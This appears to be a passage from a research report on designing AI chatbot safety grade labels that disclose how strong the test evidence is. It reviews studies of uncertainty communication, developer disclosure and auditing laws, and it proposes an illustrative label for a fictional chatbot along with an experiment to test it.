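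Such misreadings would hurt small developers most, since they can least afford large tests. But losing buyers gives Hazel's developer a reason to pay for more testing, if that can win them back.

### Doubt shown with AI answers

Researchers have also studied what happens when an AI system expresses doubt about a single answer. These experiments are only indirect evidence about grades, because users can often check an answer but can rarely check a grade.

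Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

| Group | Participants' correct answers | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 63.9% | 3.25 |
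| AI answers with "I'm not sure" on half | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 74.2% | – |

People who saw the phrases were less keen to use the system but didn't rate it as any less trustworthy. This is close to what an honest rater would want, since people relied less on weak answers without losing respect for the source. But the system was unusually bad, and people did at least as well without it. Impersonal phrases, such as "it's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

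*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People rated answers marked high-confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). Once they learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended mostly on that. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points for high-confidence answers and 0.41 for low-confidence ones.

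The smaller fall in trust suggests that admitting doubt reduces later disappointment, as it did with the vaccine. However, people who saw "high" may have lost more trust because they started with more. First impressions of an AI grade probably last longer than those of an answer.

Too much detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions. Highlighting individual words that were uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. Showing the uncertainty of each step in its reasoning made them less likely to check other sources, perhaps because the detail made the system look thorough. A detailed display of evidence beside a grade could likewise discourage buyers from reading the full report.

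### Who gains from hiding or exaggerating doubt

The experiments with unmarked evidence suggest that a developer with a good grade can gain by not disclosing how weak the evidence is. Schneider and colleagues note that communicators who want to persuade may feel justified in leaving out such information, for example to promote a health precaution. Leaving it out can also make a text more persuasive. In the nuclear power experiment by Kerr and colleagues, people trusted the persuasive text less but supported the power plant more after reading it. A company that cares more about short-term sales than its reputation might accept that loss of trust.

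A developer with a bad grade has an incentive to exaggerate the uncertainty. Dries and colleagues note that some groups have exploited scientific uncertainty to create distrust in evidence about tobacco and climate change. The makers of Aspen and Maple could both complain that the tests were inconclusive, but only Aspen's maker would have a point. Aspen's five violations in 100 prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. Even if a third of Maple's 600 violations were scoring errors, 400 would remain.

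A developer may dismiss a "Poor" grade because the test used only 100 prompts. The issuer can respond by stating whether that doubt could change the grade. It should also apply the same standard to good results, so that the developer can't advertise an "Excellent" from a test of the same size.

Raters have an incentive to sound confident, because a journalist with room for one sentence may prefer "C" to "probably a C, possibly a D or a B". But a confident rater risks losing trust if people find out that it was wrong. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* reports experiments in which sources lost trust after making an error, but their rivals didn't gain any. In the first experiment, trust in a neutral source averaged 3.95 when nobody made an error, 2.36 after its own error and about 3.5 after someone else's.

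A careful AI rater therefore can't expect to gain the readers a careless one loses, and might even be hurt by the careless rater's mistakes. Competition alone probably won't reward raters for admitting weak evidence, but large buyers, such as school systems, could do so by refusing to consider grades published without information about the evidence.

### The case for a plain grade

Many readers won't understand the extra information. In the trials of summaries about glasses and COVID-19, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that only 21% to 36% of people who saw a margin of error understood the statistical uncertainty. Printing the margin still helped, because almost nobody understood the uncertainty without it. Being candid also takes more words. The balanced vaccine text in the experiment by Kerr and colleagues had 542 words,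 and the persuasive one had 289.

Admitting uncertainty can also make good advice less effective. In the glasses trials, reporting uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases, even though wearing them is cheap and harmless. Similarly, a plain "Unacceptable" may keep more children away from a dangerous app than the same grade with caveats.

These are good reasons to keep the grade short and to leave doubts off the front of the label when they wouldn't change what a reader should do. A parent loses nothing by seeing only "Poor" beside Maple. But Hazel was graded "Excellent" on a result that a chatbot deserving only "Good" could easily have got, and a parent who would choose Hazel only if it were "Excellent" needs to know that before deciding.

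## Building and testing a label that shows the evidence

A label can only show evidence that its issuer has seen. Some issuers run their own tests, but others depend on what developers publish. Developers write mostly for specialists and often leave out basic facts about their tests.

### What developers disclose

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and many developers adopted the format without filling it in. In *RiskRAG* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated the wording of other cards, so their warnings gave readers no evidence about the particular model.

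Newer standards concentrate on tests. Under the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, reports should state the number of test questions, whether anyone compared the automatic evaluator with human markers, and the ranges and repeat runs that issuers need. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. Each company had used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave confidence intervals for it, but Google omitted the human expert scores that the other two reported. None of the companies printed an example question from its tests or stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

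OpenAI's report shows how much a missing detail can matter. In it, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test where each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that this potentially dangerous ability hadn't improved, and an interval around 59% wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

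STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist with a poor test. It is also meant for developers and expert reviewers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) aims to reach other readers too. Its software collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and flags what is missing, but it doesn't assign letter grades. Its summary mode turns a gap in the technical data into a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

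The gaps were very common. For 96.5% of results, testers had left out at least one setting that other people would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. A score with a missing setting may still be right, but nobody else can check it. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

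That threshold doesn't account for chance, so a reader can't tell whether two reports really disagree or differ only because their samples were small. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists and policy staff and received generally positive feedback, but they have not yet systematically tested whether the plain sentences help people understand the results.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only disasters such as an incident that kills or seriously injures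 more than 50 people, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot giving one teenager dangerous advice.

The disclosure provisions don't mention sample sizes, ranges or scoring errors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer can comply by publishing a system card, and may redact trade secrets if it describes what it removed. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest "low" rating based on little evidence would therefore probably be legal.

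Another reason SB 53 does little for ordinary readers is that they are not its intended audience. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. The European Union's AI Act is even less useful to the public in this respect because developers send similar disclosures to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

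Newer US laws concern who checks developers' claims. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large developers, MLex (2026) reported. California followed in September with two laws. One sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The other creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. These laws may give issuers better evidence, but issuers will still have to explain it.

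### User studies of AI cards and labels

Researchers have tested AI cards and labels on readers, but have mostly measured whether readers like them and can use them to argue a case. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 Americans a one-page card about one AI system and a full report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

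| Participants | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card | Share who preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

People also finished faster with the card. These are large improvements, though emails scored higher if they covered risks, mitigations and benefits, which were also headings on the card. The researchers didn't test whether anyone understood how strong the evidence was, so a participant could have got full marks for an email that repeated a claim based on one bad test.

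Some readers suspected that a short document was hiding something. One developer thought there might be "something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but found the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short card.

Rao and colleagues built software that fills in the risk section of a model card from other cards and from news reports of AI incidents. Of 50 developers, 74% preferred its reports to ordinary cards. Another 115 people, including designers and media professionals, then used the reports to choose between two AI models. They gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously. But these measures can't show whether readers learned to tell strong evidence from weak or only became more cautious about every model.

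Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about labels for image-recognition models that looked like EU energy labels. Eleven had engineering or expert skills in AI, and none was a complete novice. Most of the reported first impressions were favourable, and one interviewee called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended heavily on who had issued the label, but they disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. Interviews like these are good for finding problems with a design, but they can't show how often the public would misread it.

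Studies of certification marks have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one experiment in which a trust label for AI increased trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. Trust is a poor measure of success, because a seal that increases trust in a barely tested product does harm. In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, Judd and McGregor warn that a single seal could encourage blind trust. They propose judging labels by whether people make informed decisions, reach accurate conclusions about hazards and feel able to decide. Their proposal is a good basis for a test, but it includes no results.

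### Assembling a label for Larch

Larch's label starts with the grade and its scope on the same line, so that people copy them together. The measured grade is "Excellent", but the range around the score also reaches "Very Good", so the label gives both grades. Next come the count and then the range, drawn across the grading scale.

The label also needs a date and should show whether the test still separates the leading models. Suppose the five leading models, including Larch, had between 10 and 30 violations in 10,000, and none had any on self-harm. Printing those figures lets readers see that the test as a whole separates the best of these models from the worst, but its self-harm questions don't. The label then lists untested areas, with the same entries for every product.

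The evidence rating comes last and is the hardest part to word. Larch's 12,000 prompts are strong evidence about single questions in English but almost no evidence about long conversations. "Evidence: limited" would understate the evidence for the grade as printed, and "Evidence: strong" would mislead a parent whose child talks to Larch for hours. The rating therefore has to name the kind of use it covers, which should be the way most readers will use the product.

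The shortest version leaves out the rating's adjective and keeps the reason for it.

> Illustration, one line: Larch 2 is Excellent or Very Good on single questions in English; long conversations not tested (March 2026).

A short panel would suit a results page or an app store.

| Illustration, short panel | Larch, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Grade | Excellent or Very Good at refusing hazardous single questions in English |
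| What we found | 12 violations in 12,000 test prompts, or 10 in 10,000. The true rate is probably between 5 and 17 in 10,000. |
| Grades Larch might deserve | Poor · Fair · Good · Very Good ━━ · Excellent ●━━ |
| Under deliberate attack | 74 violations in 1,200 test prompts, or about 600 in 10,000 |
| Date and rivals | We tested Larch in March 2026. The five leading models had from 10 to 30 violations in 10,000. On self-harm, none had any. |
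| Not tested | Long conversations, Hindi |
| Tested, not published | Use of web and email |
| Evidence about everyday use | Limited, because nobody has tested long conversations |

The row on attacks seems at odds with the word "Excellent", since the violation rate is about 60 times higher under attack. It belongs there because a curious teenager may well try a jailbreak found online. The full page would open with the panel, then give details that could change a careful buyer's mind.

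> Illustration, full page (continued from the panel)
>
> We asked Larch 12,000 questions once each, with 1,000 on each of twelve subjects. The writers based them on 4,000 starting ideas, so some questions resemble one another and the true range may be wider than the one we give.
>
> An AI system marked the answers. People reread the 12 it flagged and confirmed that all 12 were violations. They also reread 1,000 of the others and found no violations, but a check of that size could have missed about 36 in the whole test. If it missed that many, Larch's grade would be Very Good instead of Excellent.
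>
> Larch had no violations in 1,000 questions about self-harm. A test of this size could miss a rate of up to 30 in 10,000. The other leading models had no violations either, so this result is no reason to choose Larch over them.
>
> The developer has tested how Larch uses the web and email but has not shown us the results.
>
> We tested only Larch's answers, so we don't know whether people who use it come to less harm.
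>
> The developer paid our standard fee. It could correct factual errors on this page, but it did not choose the questions or the grade.
>
> This grade is for version 2 only. It ends when the developer releases a new version, or when most leading models reach the top grade. You can report dangerous answers to us.

### Who should rate the evidence

Developers shouldn't rate the evidence for their own models, since outsiders may judge it differently. METR did so when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. An independent issuer also has a conflict of interest, because its grades look more valuable if it calls its evidence strong.

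Auditors of AI companies face similar problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and jobs at AI companies. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

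An assurance level rates the evidence about a company, and a label could include it in plain words. Few parents would understand "AAL-1", and many might assume that a company at level 4 is safer than one at level 1. For AAL-1, the label could instead say "The auditors relied mainly on information from the company", which avoids both problems.

For a chatbot, the issuer could rate the evidence by published rules and pay an outside body to recheck a sample of its ratings every year. A rule might reserve "strong" for products with results in every area on the fixed list. Developers could exploit that rule by running only ten prompts in an area such as Hindi, so each area needs a minimum number of prompts. Even 300 prompts with no violations would rule out only violation rates above about 1%.

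Some evidence, such as detailed questions about chemical weapons, is too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers show such details to an independent party and publish that party's statement. A label could report the review in one sentence: "An outside reviewer has checked these results, which we can't publish for safety reasons."

### When to issue no grade

An issuer can sometimes give a grade even when the range is wide. For example, Hazel's single violation in 1,000 prompts is compatible with "Good", "Very Good" and "Excellent", so the issuer can print "Good or better", a weaker claim than "Excellent" but one that the test supports.

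The issuer should withhold a good grade if nobody has tested the product's main use. A companion app that people talk to every evening shouldn't get "Excellent" based only on its answers to single questions. The issuer should also withhold a good grade if the developer chose which results the issuer could see, or if scoring errors could move the product by several grades. The label can still show the counts, below the reason for the missing grade.

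A grade can also become out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend withdrawing them automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Larch's grade would be withdrawn when version 3 replaced version 2.

If this rule applied to bad grades, a developer could erase a "Poor" by releasing a minor update. The issuer should instead print "Version 2: Poor. Version 3: not tested" until it has tested the new version.

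### A randomised test of the label

None of the user studies shows whether Larch's panel would work better than a bare grade, but an online experiment could. It would compare three formats: the grade alone, the grade with an evidence rating and its reason, and the full panel. Each participant would see one of four invented chatbots. Larch and Hazel are graded "Excellent" and Maple and Aspen "Poor", but Larch and Maple were each tested on 12,000 prompts, Hazel on 1,000 and Aspen on 100. Larch and Maple would also need results from long conversations before the label could truthfully call their evidence strong.

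When the label shows only the grade, Larch and Hazel share one label and Maple and Aspen share another, so this format needs only two groups. The other two formats need four each. An eleventh group would see a description of a chatbot with no grade. Everyone would learn that similar chatbots break the rules on about 1% of hazardous prompts.

The three standards from the FDA's food-label study need one change for bad grades: weak evidence should make a "Poor" chatbot look safer.

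| Standard | Question to participants | Result needed for "Excellent" | Result needed for "Poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers notice weak evidence | How much good evidence is there about this chatbot's safety? | Lower answers for Hazel than for Larch | Lower answers for Aspen than for Maple |
| The label corrects the impression a grade gives | The same question | Hazel's label undoes some of the increase that the grade alone causes, compared with no grade | Aspen's label does the same |
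| Views of the product move the right way | How many of 10,000 hazardous questions would get a dangerous answer? | Higher answers for Hazel than for Larch | Lower answers for Aspen than for Maple |

People greatly overestimate small risks, so the researchers should compare estimates between groups rather than expect accurate ones. They should also test comprehension by asking participants what nobody has tested and whether "limited" describes the chatbot or the tests. To measure reliance, they could ask participants whether they would let a 14-year-old use the chatbot alone and whether they would look for more information first.

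Asking people to choose between chatbots would test whether they can use what they have understood. Everyone who saw a grade would choose one chatbot from each of two pairs, with labels in the format they had already seen. In the first pair, Larch and Hazel have the same grade and score, and Larch is the better choice because its test was larger. In the second, Hazel is paired with a "Good" chatbot that had 120 violations in 12,000 prompts. Hazel is the better choice because even the top of its range, about 56 violations per 10,000 prompts, is below the bottom of the other chatbot's range, about 83. People who ignore the amount of evidence will have no reason to prefer Larch in the first pair, and people who take "little tested" to mean "unsafe" will reject Hazel in the second.

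A small bonus would give participants a reason to choose carefully. A computer could draw a plausible true violation rate for the chosen chatbot, simulate 10,000 answers at that rate, and deduct money from the bonus for each violation.

For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of participants needed in each is

n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

with the usual 80% power and 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a small effect, d = 0.2, takes 393 people per group, or about 400, and eleven groups make 4,400. Groups of this size could also detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing Larch over Hazel. If the researchers expected to exclude a tenth of participants for careless answers, they would need to recruit about 4,900.

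Testing whether the panel works better than the short rating takes more people, because the researchers would have to compare two gaps between Larch and Hazel, one with the panel and one with the rating. Chance affects all four averages, so detecting a 0.2 advantage for the panel takes about 785 people per group. With 800 people in each of the eight groups that see evidence and 400 in each of the other three, the experiment would need 7,600 people, slightly more than the FDA's largest food-label study.

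The researchers should decide in advance which results would justify using each format. A sensible rule would be to adopt the shortest label that meets all three standards and improves the choice between Larch and Hazel without making people choose Hazel's worse rival over Hazel. They should also record participants' opinions of AI before the test, since enthusiasts and sceptics may react in opposite ways.

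The one-line version needs a different test because it is meant to survive copying. Participants could read a short news story containing the line and then write a message about Larch to a friend, similar to the emails in the study by Bogucka and colleagues. The markers would count how many messages mentioned that nobody had tested long conversations.

Purchasing officers and security chiefs would need a separate study. They are much harder to recruit than the general public, and with 100 per group the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4, twice as large. A null result therefore wouldn't show that the label makes no difference to professionals.
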